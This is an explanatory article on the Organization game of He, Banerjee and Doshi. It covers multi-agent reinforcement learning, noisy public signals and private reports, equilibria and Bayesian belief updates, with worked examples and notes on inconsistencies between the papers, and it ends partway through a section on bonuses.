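# Coordination among agents that see a noisy public signal and private reports of each other's actions

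## The problem and the ideas it rests on

In game theory and multi-agent reinforcement learning (the study of how several programs learn by trial and error to act in a shared world), a long-standing problem concerns agents that depend on a common condition none of them can see. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm or a piece of software. Every agent receives the same rough signal about the condition, and each also gets its own unreliable information about what the others did. Each agent must use this information to choose between what benefits itself and what benefits the group.

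The employees of a company are in roughly this position. They cannot see the company's true financial health. They can see the order book, which is fuller when the company is doing well, but the same number of orders is possible at different levels of health. Each employee also has some idea of what colleagues have done, and some of that is wrong. An employee can spend the year working for the company's success or arguing for a larger raise from a fixed pool. If everyone argues for a raise, the company declines and bonuses shrink. But if enough colleagues work for the company's success, an employee who argues for a raise instead may well be better off.

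He, Banerjee and Doshi posed the problem in this form in *Cooperative-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Rewards*, a 2020 preprint that became a conference paper in 2021. They wanted to test learning programs on a task that mixes cooperation and competition. In their Organization game (called the Organization domain, or Org, in the papers), each employee chooses between self, balance and group actions, and the company's health rises or falls depending on which actions the staff as a whole favors.

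Economists had by then studied much the same information structure for decades, mostly to understand cartels. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) trace the question to George Stigler, who in 1964 described an industry in which everyone can see the quantities firms sell but not the prices rivals charge. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied a cartel whose members can't see each other's output, only the market price, which also moves with demand. A low price could therefore mean either weak demand or a cheating rival. Radner (1986), in *Repeated Partnership Games with Imperfect Monitoring and No Discounting*, studied partnerships in which the others' actions affect a partner only through a result that all can see, such as output or profit.

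In the cartel and the partnership, all players see the same imperfect signal. Kandori (2001), in *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, surveyed the harder case in which each agent gets its own imperfect information about the others, and attributed the difficulty to the players' lack of common information. In the Organization game, all agents see the same order book, but each has private impressions of its colleagues.

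### What one agent sees and believes

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next. In the company, it is the level of financial health, which is a *hidden state* because no employee observes it directly. The *joint action* is the set of all agents' actions in one step, and it helps determine the next state. For example, if most employees look after themselves, financial health drops.

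An *observation* is whatever an agent receives from the world in one step. A *public signal*, such as the order count, is an observation that is the same for all agents and depends on the hidden state or on the group's actions. A *private report* is one agent's observation of another agent's action, and it may be wrong. For example, an employee may think a colleague spent the month on self-promotion when the colleague was sorting out a late delivery. The *noise level* ε is the probability that a private report names an action the other agent did not take, so ε = 0.2 means that one report in five is wrong.

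Rewards have two parts as well. The *individual reward* is what an agent earns from its own action, such as a raise, and the *group reward* is what every agent receives equally from the joint action, such as the benefit of a good year for the firm. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. A reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9 and one step per year, a bonus of 100 due in two years counts as 81 today.

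A *policy* is a rule that turns what an agent has seen and done into an action or probabilities of actions. An example is "Work for the company unless orders have fallen two months running", which needs memory, as policies typically do. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that when the state is hidden, a policy that uses only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history.

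Histories grow without limit, though, so a single agent does better to carry a *belief*: a probability distribution over what it cannot see, which it updates by Bayes' rule. Suppose the agent has belief b, takes action a and then observes o. Its new belief in each state s′ is

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The sum on the right is the agent's predicted probability of state s′. It averages T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a turns state s into s′, over the states the agent thought possible. The agent then multiplies this prediction by Z(o | s′, a), the probability of seeing o in state s′, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one.

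A single-agent decision problem with this structure is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. (If the agent can see the state, it is a Markov decision process, or MDP.) The standard example is the tiger game, which *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi 2011, first published in 2005) uses to build up its own theory. A contestant faces two doors, one hiding a prize with a payoff of 10 and the other a tiger with a payoff of −100. Listening has a payoff of −1, and the growl seems to come from the tiger's door 85 percent of the time.

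If the contestant starts out thinking the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, one growl from the left raises the probability that it is on the left to 0.85. Opening the right door then has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is worse than the −1 for listening again. A second growl from the left raises the probability to about 0.97, and the expected reward for opening the right door rises to about 6.7. An agent acting alone can forget the individual growls, because its belief holds everything from the past that is useful for deciding.

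### What changes with several agents

The general model of several agents with a hidden state is the *partially observable stochastic game* (POSG). It has a set of agents, a set of states with a starting distribution, and a discount factor. Each agent has a set of actions, a set of observations and a reward function. T gives the probabilities of moving between states given the joint action, and Z gives the probabilities of the agents' observations. The Organization game is a POSG because the employees see different reports and earn different amounts.

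Several better-known models are special cases of POSGs. A POSG with only one agent is a POMDP. If all agents see the state exactly, it is a *stochastic game*. If all agents receive the same reward, it is a *decentralised POMDP*, or Dec-POMDP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small Dec-POMDP in which two rescuers look for a victim behind one of two doors. Each gets a private signal that is right with probability 0.8 and must pick a door without consulting the other. Together they score 10 if both choose correctly, lose 10 if both choose wrongly, and are penalised if they choose different doors.

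The Organization game would become a Dec-POMDP if the company pooled all pay and gave every employee the total. The question in the original game is what employees will do given what each stands to gain. The pooled version has a well-defined best answer, an *optimal joint policy*, which is a set of policies, one for each agent, that gives the group the highest total reward. There may be several equally good ones, and an optimal joint policy need not be best for each agent alone.

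In the tiger game, a single agent can replace its history with a belief about the state. With a second agent, that belief is not enough, because what happens next also depends on the other agent's action, which depends on observations the first agent has not seen. Each agent therefore needs a belief about both the state and the other's history, which leads to beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on.

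Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi proposed the *interactive POMDP*, or I-POMDP, to handle this from one agent's point of view. Its hidden state includes both the physical state and models of the other agents. A model can be crude ("picks every action with equal probability", or a small machine that switches between fixed habits), or it can describe the other agent as choosing rationally given its beliefs and preferences. To keep the chain of beliefs about beliefs finite, they define the models in levels. A level-0 agent treats everyone else as noise in the environment and therefore faces an ordinary POMDP, a level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, and so on. In the Organization game, He and colleagues use crude models for the employees.

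In the two-player version of the tiger game, each player also hears creaks, which indicate with 90 percent accuracy whether the other player opened a door and which one. These are private reports in the sense above. They matter because the game puts the tiger behind a random door again whenever anyone opens one, so the growls a player has heard may no longer indicate where the tiger is. An agent using a plain POMDP can only treat the other player's actions as a constant level of noise, whereas an agent using an I-POMDP can update its beliefs about the other player during the game. An I-POMDP therefore models one participant's view of a situation that a POSG describes from outside.

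### Two vocabularies for one problem

Economists came to this problem through *repeated games*, in which the same players play the same game repeatedly. They sort these games by *monitoring*, meaning what players learn about past play. Under *perfect monitoring*, every player sees exactly what the others did. Under *public monitoring*, all players see the same imperfect signal of past play, as when every firm sees the market price. Under *private monitoring*, each player sees its own signal, as when each employee hears different things about colleagues.

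Garrido-Merchán matches these terms with those of reinforcement learning. In public monitoring, all agents share the same noisy observation, while in private monitoring each agent receives a separate noisy observation.

| Game theory | Reinforcement learning | In the company |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Policy | What to do after each possible past |
| Discount factor, often δ, read as patience | Discount factor γ, a parameter of the total reward | How much next year's bonus counts now |
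| A player's private information | Action-observation history | Orders seen, reports heard, own past actions |
| Public monitoring | Shared noisy observation | The order book |
| Private monitoring | Separate noisy observation for each agent | Impressions of colleagues |
| POSG with a common payoff | Dec-POMDP | Everyone receives the pooled total |
| Nash equilibrium | Fixed point of self-play, where agents that train against one another stop changing | Nobody gains by changing alone |

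Garrido-Merchán distinguishes entries that are identities from entries that are only likenesses. A POSG with a common payoff and a Dec-POMDP are the same mathematical object, but the order book only resembles the public signal in a standard repeated game. That signal is about the latest joint action, and the only hidden information that carries over to the next round is the players' memories of their own moves. The order book depends on the company's health, which accumulates the effects of many past joint actions. Theorems about public monitoring are therefore a guide to the Organization game, but they do not automatically apply to it.

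### Dilemmas and equilibria

In a *social dilemma*, each agent does better by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest case. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is an example. *An Example of a Repeated Partnership Game with Discounting* (Radner, Myerson and Maskin, 1986) describes a model closer to the company. Two partners each choose how much effort to put into a project, and neither can see the other's effort. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the sum of their efforts, capped at 1. Success is worth 1 to each partner, and a partner who makes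 effort *a* bears a cost of *q·a²*.

When q = 2.5, each partner puts in an effort of 0.2 in the Nash equilibrium. Raising effort a slightly increases a partner's expected gain at a rate of 1 and cost at a rate of 2qa, so each stops where 2qa = 1. The project then succeeds with probability 0.4, and each partner's expected payoff is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If both put in 0.4, each would expect 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, but either one could then drop back to 0.2 and expect 0.5 while the other kept working at 0.4. Each partner's effort benefits both equally, but in equilibrium each ignores the other's half of the benefit.

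Agents can fail to coordinate even when their interests don't conflict. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which both agents always receive the same reward but can still get stuck in a poor outcome. For example, two colleagues might share a reward of 0 if both keep an old procedure, 10 if both switch to a new one, and −5 if only one switches. Both keeping the old procedure is a Nash equilibrium, because switching alone would lower the reward from 0 to −5. Every optimal joint policy of a Dec-POMDP is a Nash equilibrium, but many Nash equilibria are far from optimal.

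### How agents learn to act

So far the agents have known the rules. In *reinforcement learning* they usually do not, and they adjust their policies in response to the rewards they get. An *independent learner* does this using only its own observations and rewards, and treats the other agents as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán explains that this is legitimate when the others keep to fixed policies, because the learner then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, but not when they are learning too.

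*Centralised training* gives the learning procedure more information than the agents will have when they act. In centralised training for decentralised execution, a simulator might reveal the company's true health and everyone's actions during training, and each agent then acts on its own order counts and private reports. Amato calls this the most common approach and says it fits cooperative problems most naturally. He and his colleagues object that many methods for mixed settings need agents to exchange information explicitly, which competitors may be unwilling to do.

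Many of these methods are *actor-critic* methods, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates expected reward. The actor often learns from the *advantage*, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the critic's estimate of the reward from state s onwards under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is its estimate if the agent takes action a first. If V(s) is 10 and Q(s, a) is 12 for the group action, the advantage is 2, and the update makes the actor choose the group action more often. When the state is hidden, a history or a belief replaces s.

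A *centralised critic* uses information from all agents. Execution can still be decentralised because only training requires the critic (*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The critic evaluates the agents' current separate policies, not a central plan as its name might suggest (*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, 2024). In interactive advantage actor-critic (IA2C), developed by He, Banerjee and Doshi, each agent instead has its own actor and critic and keeps beliefs about how the others behave (*Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, 2021).

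### Where the difficulty lies

An employee first has to work out how healthy the company is and what colleagues are likely to do. A thin order book can occur at more than one level of health. A report that a colleague chose the self action may be an error, or it may be the first sign that the whole department is about to do the same. The employee has to weigh the report against the order book and what is already known about that colleague.

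Even if the employee gets all of this right, cooperation still has to be worthwhile. In a repeated game, it is worthwhile because colleagues respond to what they observe, for example by withdrawing their own effort after bad signs. But bad signs also appear when everyone has behaved well, so a response strong enough to deter shirking will sometimes punish people who did nothing wrong. If each employee has seen different signs, they may also disagree about whether there is anything to respond to.

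A cooperative arrangement may exist without the agents finding it. Agents that start out ignorant have to discover it together by trial and error, while every change in one agent's policy alters the problem the others are trying to learn.

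## The Organization game: its states, signals, actions and rewards

He and colleagues model a company as a game with a fixed set of health levels, a fixed set of actions for each employee and short rules connecting the two. Anyone who knew the starting level and everyone's actions could predict the company's health exactly. The game is difficult because of what the employees can't see and what each of them earns.

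### Health, orders and reports

Financial health has five levels: very low, low, medium, high and very high. Every employee sees the same rough count of orders. Orders are *meager* when health is very low or low, *several* when it is medium or high, and *many* when it is very high.

This public signal is coarse but deterministic. A company at medium or high health always shows "several", so looking at the order book again doesn't help, whereas a second growl in the tiger game did. Remembering earlier signals can help. If "many" changes to "several", health must have dropped from very high to high, because it never falls by more than one level in a step.

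Published accounts are inconsistent about how the signals depend on the state. A caption in the 2021 paper calls the signals non-deterministic, although its text assigns each level exactly one signal. He, Doshi and Banerjee (2023), in *Latent Interactive A2C for Improved RL in Open Many-Agent Systems*, call the orders "noisy indicators" of the state but give the same fixed assignment. In *Robust Individualistic Learning in Many-Agent Systems*, He, Doshi and Banerjee added noise at a level of 0.2 to both public and private observations in their experiments, so their results may concern a harder game than the original rules describe. The appendix of that paper also has "many" appear at high health, while the main text reserves it for very high health.

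Private reports are noisy in every version. After each step, an employee receives a report of each colleague's action as self, balance or group. Each report is correct with probability 0.8, so the noise level ε is 0.2, split evenly between the two wrong actions at 0.1 each. With three colleagues, the chance that all three reports are correct is 0.8³, or about 0.51. The reports depend only on colleagues' actions and carry no direct information about the company's health.

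### Three actions and a majority rule

The self action benefits only the employee who takes it. The group action benefits the company at the employee's expense, and the balance action does some of each.

The next health level depends on how many employees chose self and how many chose group, while balance choices are ignored. Health falls by one level if more chose self, rises by one if more chose group, and stays the same if the numbers are equal. If every employee chose group, it rises by two levels. Health can't go below very low or above very high, so at high health even a unanimous group choice raises it by only one level. He and colleagues point out that a minority can then choose something else and earn more without reducing that gain.

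The papers call the result of this count a self, balance or group "joint action". That term also means the full list of what everyone did, so *outcome* is clearer.

The size of the majority has little effect on health. In a company of a hundred, 34 group choices against 33 self choices raise health by one level, and so do 99 against 1. One employee's choice therefore affects health only when the count is nearly even or when that employee is the last one needed for unanimity.

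### What each action earns

Each employee's pay in a step is the sum of the individual reward, the group reward and a bonus. The first two depend on the constants r, β, α and c. We write d for (1 + β)/α.

| | Individual reward, if the employee chose it | Group reward to everyone, if it is the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Self | β·r | 0 |
| Balance | c·d·r | (1 − c)·d·r |
| Group | 0 | r |

The constant c lies between 0 and 1 and divides the value of balance between the employee and the group. With r = 1, the other constants must satisfy 1 < d < β, which places balance between group and self. When health is very low, every employee also receives a penalty p, whatever action they took.

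This example of one step has four employees, with r = 1, β = 3, α = 2 and c = 0.5. These values keep the arithmetic simple and are not the ones behind the published results. They give d = 2, so an employee earns 3 for choosing self, 1 for choosing balance and nothing for choosing group. Everyone also receives 1 if the outcome is group or balance, and nothing if it is self.

Suppose Ana chooses self, Ben chooses balance, and Chloe and Dev choose group. The two group choices outnumber the one self choice, so health rises by one level and everyone receives the group reward of 1. Ana earns 3 + 1 = 4, Ben earns 1 + 1 = 2, and Chloe and Dev earn 1 each, for a total of 8. Other joint actions compare as follows, before any bonus or penalty.

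| Joint action | Pay to each employee | Total | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| All group | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | Up two |
| One self, one balance, two group | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 8 | Up one |
| All balance | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | Unchanged |
| Two self, two group | 4, 4, 1, 1 | 10 | Unchanged |
| All self | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | Down one |

The highest total for a joint action that raises health by one level comes from one self, one balance and two group actions. For one that leaves health unchanged, it comes from two self and two group actions. Compared with leaving health unchanged, the staff's best total is 2 lower when they raise health by a level and 2 higher when they let it fall by a level.

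### The bonus

The bonus represents a share of last year's profit. In the formula that He and colleagues give, every employee receives a fraction φ, between 0 and 1, of the previous step's rewards:

bonusₜ = φ · (Σᵢ Rᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + R₀,ₜ₋₁)

Here Rᵢ is employee i's individual reward and R₀ is the group reward. With φ = 0.1, the step in which Ana chose self and Ben chose balance produces individual rewards of 3 and 1 and a group reward of 1, so everyone's next bonus is 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.5. The next bonus is 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 each after a step in which everyone chose self, and 0.1 each after a step in which everyone chose group. The formula adds up all the individual rewards but counts the group reward once, however many people receive it. So with these values, the bonus is largest after the step that did the company most harm, which is odd for a profit share.

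The bonus also breaks the *Markov property*, which models in this field usually assume. Under this property, the current state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next, including the reward. Two companies at medium health can owe their staff different bonuses, so the health level is no longer enough to serve as the state. He et al. restore the property by adding the last step's reward to the state and letting the employee observe it.

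In doing so they switch to a different bonus. If xₜ is the sum of an employee's own individual reward and the group reward, that employee's full reward becomes

uₜ = xₜ + φ · uₜ₋₁

This version uses the employee's own earlier reward instead of everyone's. The bonus compounds because the previous step's reward already included a bonus, so a reward from three steps ago contributes φ³ of its value. The 2020 preprint by He and colleagues also contains both versions, and the papers do not reconcile them.

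A group reward of zero means that self choices outnumbered group choices, and an employee can infer this without noise from their own past reward. The paper lists the past reward among the public observations, but two employees who chose different actions will see different rewards.

He and colleagues use the compounding bonus to show that φ can change which policy is best. They compare two four-step reward sequences for one employee. The first is βr, βr, r, βr and the second is βr, βr, dr, dr. With the illustrative values, these are 3, 3, 1, 3 and 3, 3, 2, 2, and both add up to 10 without a bonus. With a bonus, the second sequence earns exactly φ more, because its extra unit in step three generates a bonus in step four. The first sequence's extra unit comes in step four, too late to generate a bonus.

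For their own comparison, they set d to 9/4. If r = 1 and β = 4, the first sequence scores 13 and the second 12.5 without the bonus. With the bonus, the first sequence's lead becomes 0.5 − 1.25φ, so the second is better once φ exceeds 0.4. They ran a small program for every horizon from 4 to 100 steps and report that φ was always a deciding factor.

That finding depends on the game having an end. If the game goes on forever with discount factor γ, a reward of 1 under the compounding bonus is followed by bonuses with present values γφ, (γφ)² and so on. Its total value is therefore 1/(1 − γφ), or about 1.82 when γ = 0.9 and φ = 0.5. Every reward is multiplied by this same factor, whenever it comes, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. The experiments in the 2021 paper use this infinite horizon, with γ = 0.9. Under the other formula, φ still matters in an infinite game because each employee's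 reward depends partly on what colleagues earned individually.

### The optimal joint policy

The optimal joint policy restores a weak company to health and lets the staff collect rewards when it is strong. He and colleagues give its value for two employees as 226.9. Always choosing balance is worth 198, about 13 percent less. A third policy is worth 132, but it is unclear which policy this is. In both the preprint and the published paper, the text describes it as always choosing self, while the table labels it "Only Group".

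The 2021 paper and its follow-up, *Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, also describe the optimum differently, though the follow-up attributes its description to the 2021 paper.

| Health | Public signal | 2021 paper | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Meager | Group outcome | Everyone chooses group |
| Low | Meager | Group outcome | Everyone chooses group |
| Medium | Several | Group outcome | One more group choice than self choices |
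| High | Several | Balance outcome | One more group choice than self choices |
| Very high | Many | Self outcome | Everyone chooses self |

The descriptions differ once health is high. Under the first, the company reaches high health and stays there. Under the second, it continues to very high, everyone chooses self, health drops back to high, and the cycle repeats. The second also needs less information, since the employees never have to tell medium from high.

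The four-employee experiment in the 2021 paper supports the follow-up's description. The trained employees all chose group when health was very poor. In better times they settled on two group choices, one balance and one self, which is a group outcome, although the same paper prescribes a balance outcome for high health. The follow-up also works through a single step for four employees, with its own payoffs, and finds the same split best. The payoffs for that split total 13, compared with 12 for three group choices and one self choice, and 12 for two of each.

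With the illustrative values, staying at high health and cycling yield nearly equal rewards. Staying, with two self and two group choices, yields 10 a step, while cycling alternates between 8 and 12. With discounting, staying is slightly better for a company that starts at high health, because the cycle begins with the 8.

The listed payoffs don't explain why the optimum keeps the company healthy. Apart from the penalty, the rewards are the same at every level, so better health helps only by keeping the company further from very low. Employees who always knew the level could earn at least as much by letting a healthy company slide to low and keeping it just above the penalty. For the published optimum to do better, something must make high levels worth more. Rewards could rise with health, since the general notation lets both the individual and the group reward depend on the state. A margin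 of safety would also have some value if employees sometimes make mistakes or lose track of the level.

### Whether each employee would follow it

The values 226.9, 198 and 132 compare totals for the staff, so they leave open whether each employee would want to follow the optimum.

In the illustrative step, Chloe earns 1 by choosing group. If she switches to self, she earns 3, but two employees now choose self and only one chooses group. The group reward therefore disappears, and health falls by one level instead of rising by one. With these values, an employee who switches from group to self gains 3 and loses at most 1 in group reward, so the switch raises their reward in that step by at least 2, however many others choose group.

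But a single step is not a social dilemma, because everyone earns 3 if all choose self, which is more than they get if all choose balance or all choose group. The conflict arises over repeated steps, because if everyone keeps choosing self, the company's health sinks to very low and each employee earns 3 − p a step from then on. With p = 2.5 that is 0.5 a step, whereas all four could have earned 2 a step by choosing balance before health fell that far.

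Suppose health is at its lowest level and there are at least three employees, all of whom choose self whatever they see. Anyone who switches to group is outnumbered, so health stays at its lowest level and the switcher loses β·r with no benefit. Everyone choosing self is therefore a Nash equilibrium, however large the penalty is. With only two employees, one group choice cancels one self choice, so a single employee who switches can at least stop a decline.

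Self-interested employees may still be able to reach the optimum, because Chloe could lose more than her extra 2 if her colleagues respond by withdrawing their own effort.

An earlier model, the cooperative-competitive process of Wray and colleagues, avoids the issue by having its designer set a *slack*. In one form, the agents first maximise the group reward, then pursue individual reward as long as the group reward falls by no more than the slack. He and colleagues present their game as a generalisation of this model, but they solve it from each employee's point of view. Each employee alone decides how to trade group reward against individual reward, without a limit set by a designer.

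### Identical employees in different roles

Even if all four employees cared only about the total, they would still have to settle who takes which action in the split of one self, one balance and two group. Health and rewards depend only on the action configuration, meaning how many employees take each action, so all 12 ways to assign the four people to these roles are equally good for the group.

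If the employees are identical, see the same orders and follow the same deterministic rule based on those orders, they will all choose the same action. Such a rule can easily make everyone choose group or everyone choose self, but it cannot produce a mixture of actions. The difficulty arises only at the middle levels, where the optimum requires different actions from people in the same position.

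The employees could randomise, each independently choosing self with probability 1/4, balance with probability 1/4 and group with probability 1/2, which matches the desired proportions on average. The chance of getting exactly one self, one balance and two group is 12 × (1/4) × (1/4) × (1/2)² = 0.1875. Self choices outnumber group choices about 18 percent of the time, and the company then loses a level instead of gaining one. With a larger staff the proportions would be steadier, but the employees could still easily miss the required lead of a single group choice.

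The employees can solve the problem more reliably by using differences between them. If the company numbers its staff, number one can always choose self, number two balance, and the other two group. The rewards are then 4, 2, 1 and 1 in every such step, so the two in the group role would have good reason to want a change. Taking turns is fairer, because each employee would collect 4 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 8 over four such steps, an average of 2 a step, provided they all keep the same count of whose turn it is.

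Without numbers or a rota, employees can use their private histories to coordinate. Someone who receives reports that a colleague keeps choosing self might conclude that this role is taken. But the reports cover only past actions, so they help only if colleagues tend to repeat those actions. Also, about half the time, at least one of the three reports is wrong.

In the 2021 experiments each employee had its own neural networks, so training could make their policies differ, and the two-one-one split emerged without anyone assigning it. A single shared policy could not produce that split reliably from the order book alone. It would need another input that distinguishes the employees, such as an identity number or their private observations.

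### The open version

In the original game the staff never changes. In 2023, He and colleagues introduced the Open Organization game, which lets people join and leave. Employees have a fourth action, *resign*, to leave the company. A single manager can choose self, balance or group, as employees can, or can *hire* a new employee or *fire* one. (Both papers on the open version give the manager six actions but list only these five.) Firing removes the most recent hire, which He and colleagues compare to the layoffs at technology firms that had overhired during the pandemic.

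Hiring, firing and resigning have no direct effect on the company's health, and in the experiments they earn no individual reward. Health still changes depending on how self and group choices compare. Private reports match the true action with probability 1 − δ, where δ serves as the noise level.

Employees earn individual and group rewards as before. The manager's reward has a different form:

R_m = σ(Σₙ Rₙ) + R_G − C

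R_G is the group reward, and the sum adds up the individual rewards. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out as its input grows, and it represents the diminishing benefit of a larger staff. C is the cost of hiring, a fixed cost per person times the number hired in that step.

For the experiments, He and colleagues set the hiring cost to 1 and started each company with one manager and one employee. They also multiplied the manager's individual component by 0.9 raised to the power E − 1, where E is the number of employees hired, which gives about 0.48 at E = 8. Under this reward, the manager does best with eight hires, and the employees' best policy is the same as in the closed game.

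Earlier open games mostly put arrivals and departures outside the agents' control. In a highway simulation that He and colleagues cite, fast cars enter at random and vehicles leave when they drift too far from the one under study. In a firefighting game, firefighters drop out when they run out of suppressant. In the open company, the manager and the employees decide who stays, so they can change the size of the staff to raise their own rewards.

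The best division of roles also changes with the number of staff. With the illustrative payoffs, the best way for four people to raise health by one level is for one to play self, one balance and two group. For five people it is two self and three group, so after a single new hire Ben has to give up balance and the newcomer has to choose correctly between self and group. The newcomer may already be trained on the game, or may know nothing about it and start by trying actions at random.

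## What an agent can infer from public signals and private reports

To choose well, Ana has to estimate the company's health and predict what Ben, Chloe and Dev will do. Her evidence is the order book, her own pay and the noisy reports on her colleagues.

### One employee's decision problem

He and colleagues write Ana's problem as an I-POMDP whose state has three parts: the company's health, the reward Ana received in the last step, and a model of each of her colleagues. Each model consists of a fixed policy and a history of the colleague's actions and observations, which gets longer at every step. Of the three parts, Ana can see only the reward.

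The state includes the last full reward to restore the Markov property, which the bonus breaks. One number from the past is enough because, under the compounding formula, the last full reward includes the effect of earlier bonuses. Suppose φ = 0.5 and Ana earns 4 and then 1 before bonuses. Her full rewards are 4 and then 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. If Ben earns 0 and then 3, his last full reward is also 3. The company owes each of them a bonus of 1.5 in the next step, and nothing else in their pasts affects it. If the bonus is instead a share of everyone's rewards, the state needs the staff's total reward from the last step, which is also a single number.

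In the 2021 paper, He and colleagues tested whether a learning agent needs this addition to the state. A learner that did not see its last reward, and whose network had no memory, settled on a suboptimal policy. With a memory network, it reached the optimum. They concluded that the extra part of the state is necessary, but the experiment doesn't quite show this, because a memory network also retains earlier order counts, which can help an agent tell medium health from high. Also, a compounding bonus doesn't change which policy is best over an infinite horizon, so an agent needs its last reward to choose well only if it can use that reward to infer something about its colleagues.

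Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi make two assumptions about autonomy in the I-POMDP. An agent cannot directly change another agent's model, so Ana can affect Ben's beliefs only through actions that affect what he observes. An agent also cannot directly observe another agent's model. They prove that, under these assumptions, a belief over the enlarged state contains everything useful from an agent's past observations, just as a belief over the tiger's location does for a contestant playing alone.

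### Updating a belief about one colleague

Suppose Ana has several candidate models of Ben. After each step she receives a report ω about his action and a public signal o. She then updates her belief b(m) in each model m in four stages:

1. For each model, she works out the probability Pr(a | m) that Ben took each action a.
2. She multiplies it by W(ω | a), the probability of receiving the report ω if Ben took that action.
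3. She adds the action and the public signal to the model's history, so that the model is ready to predict Ben's next action.
4. She rescales the results so that they add up to one.

As a formula, this is

b′(m′) ∝ Σₘ b(m) · Σₐ Pr(a | m) · W(ω | a) · [m′ = m + (a, o)]

The bracket is 1 if m′ is the model m with a and o added to its history, and 0 otherwise. The 2021 paper also gives a two-step version that sums W over all of Ben's actions before multiplying. Taken literally, that version would give reports no effect, because with these error rates the sum is always 1. But the paper's full formula and its description of the network weight each action separately, as above.

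For the simplest example, Ana has only two models of Ben, "always self" and "always group", and gives each a probability of 0.5. She then receives a report that Ben chose group. The probability of this report is 0.8 if he always chooses group and 0.1 if he always chooses self, so her belief in "always group" becomes

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.889

A second report of group raises Ana's probability of group to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.01) = 0.985. Each report of group multiplies the odds by 8, and each report of self divides them by 8, so one of each returns her to 0.5. A report of balance doesn't change her estimate, because it is an error under both models and equally likely under each.

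Ana learns more slowly when reports are noisier. Each report changes the odds by a factor of (1 − ε) / (ε/2), which falls from 8 at ε = 0.2 to 2 at ε = 0.5. At ε = 0.5, she would need six reports of group to reach a probability of 0.985. At ε = 2/3, a report is equally likely to name each action whatever Ben did, so she learns nothing from it.

The third stage has no effect on these two models, since they ignore history. It matters for a model such as "group when orders are meager, balance when there are several, self when there are many". If Ben follows this model, Ana can predict what he will do next because she has seen the same orders. If the signals were private, she would have to estimate what he had seen. In the two-player tiger game, each player hears growls the other does not. If both players start at 0.5 and listen once, and Ana hears a growl from the left, the probability that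 the other player also heard it from the left is only 0.745. After a second round of listening, she has to consider three possible beliefs the other player could hold instead of two.

Shared information also simplifies planning for a whole team. Garrido-Merchán describes a theorem for teams whose members share part of their history. It turns the team's problem into a POMDP for one imaginary coordinator, who uses the shared information to give each member a rule for responding to private information.

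### What the order book adds

A change in orders is also evidence about what the staff just did. Suppose orders were "several", Ana thought medium and high health equally likely, and she chose group. She believes each of her three colleagues is equally likely to be an "always self" or an "always group" employee. The table shows what she can infer about Ben from the next order count alone, and from that count together with a report that he chose group. It leaves out the reports on Chloe and Dev.

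| Orders after the step | Probability if Ben chose group | Probability if Ben chose self | Belief that Ben chose group | With a report of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.970 |
| Several | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.842 |
| Meager | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |

Orders become meager only if health falls, which requires more self choices than group choices. That is impossible if Ana and Ben both chose group. So if Ana chose group and sees meager orders, she can be certain that Ben chose self and that any report that he chose group was an error.

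She learns about the company's health at the same time. If orders stay at "several", her probability that health is high rises from 0.5 to 0.6, because her own group choice made an increase more likely than a decrease. This inference depends on her beliefs about her colleagues, so if she is wrong about them, she may also be wrong about the company.

Ana learns how the group did from the order book and who did what from the private reports. If orders become "many", she can infer that at least two of her three colleagues chose group. The probability that exactly one chose self is 0.6, but she can't tell which one from the orders, so her belief that any given colleague chose group is 0.8. If she then receives a report that Ben chose self, the probability that he did so rises from 0.2 to 0.667. Her belief that Chloe chose group also rises, from 0.8 to 0.917, even without a report about Chloe,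 because at most one colleague can have chosen self and it was probably Ben.

The method in *Many Agent Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* can't make this last inference. To save memory, it assumes that the models of different colleagues are independent given the state. With five candidate models for each of three colleagues, an agent then stores 15 probabilities instead of 125. But in the example, the colleagues' actions remain linked even if Ana knows that health is now very high.

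The filter that He and colleagues use for beliefs about other agents leaves out more. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's general update weights each possible action by how well it explains the new public signal. He and colleagues simplify this by using only the action's probability under the model. Their filter adds the new order count to Ben's history but doesn't treat it as evidence about what he just did. After a report of "group", it would therefore give 0.889 whether orders became "many" or "meager".

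### What employees can infer from the bonus

An employee may also be able to learn about colleagues from the bonus, depending on which of the two published formulas applies. The *pooled bonus* is a share of the whole staff's rewards, and the compounding *personal bonus* is a share of the employee's own last reward.

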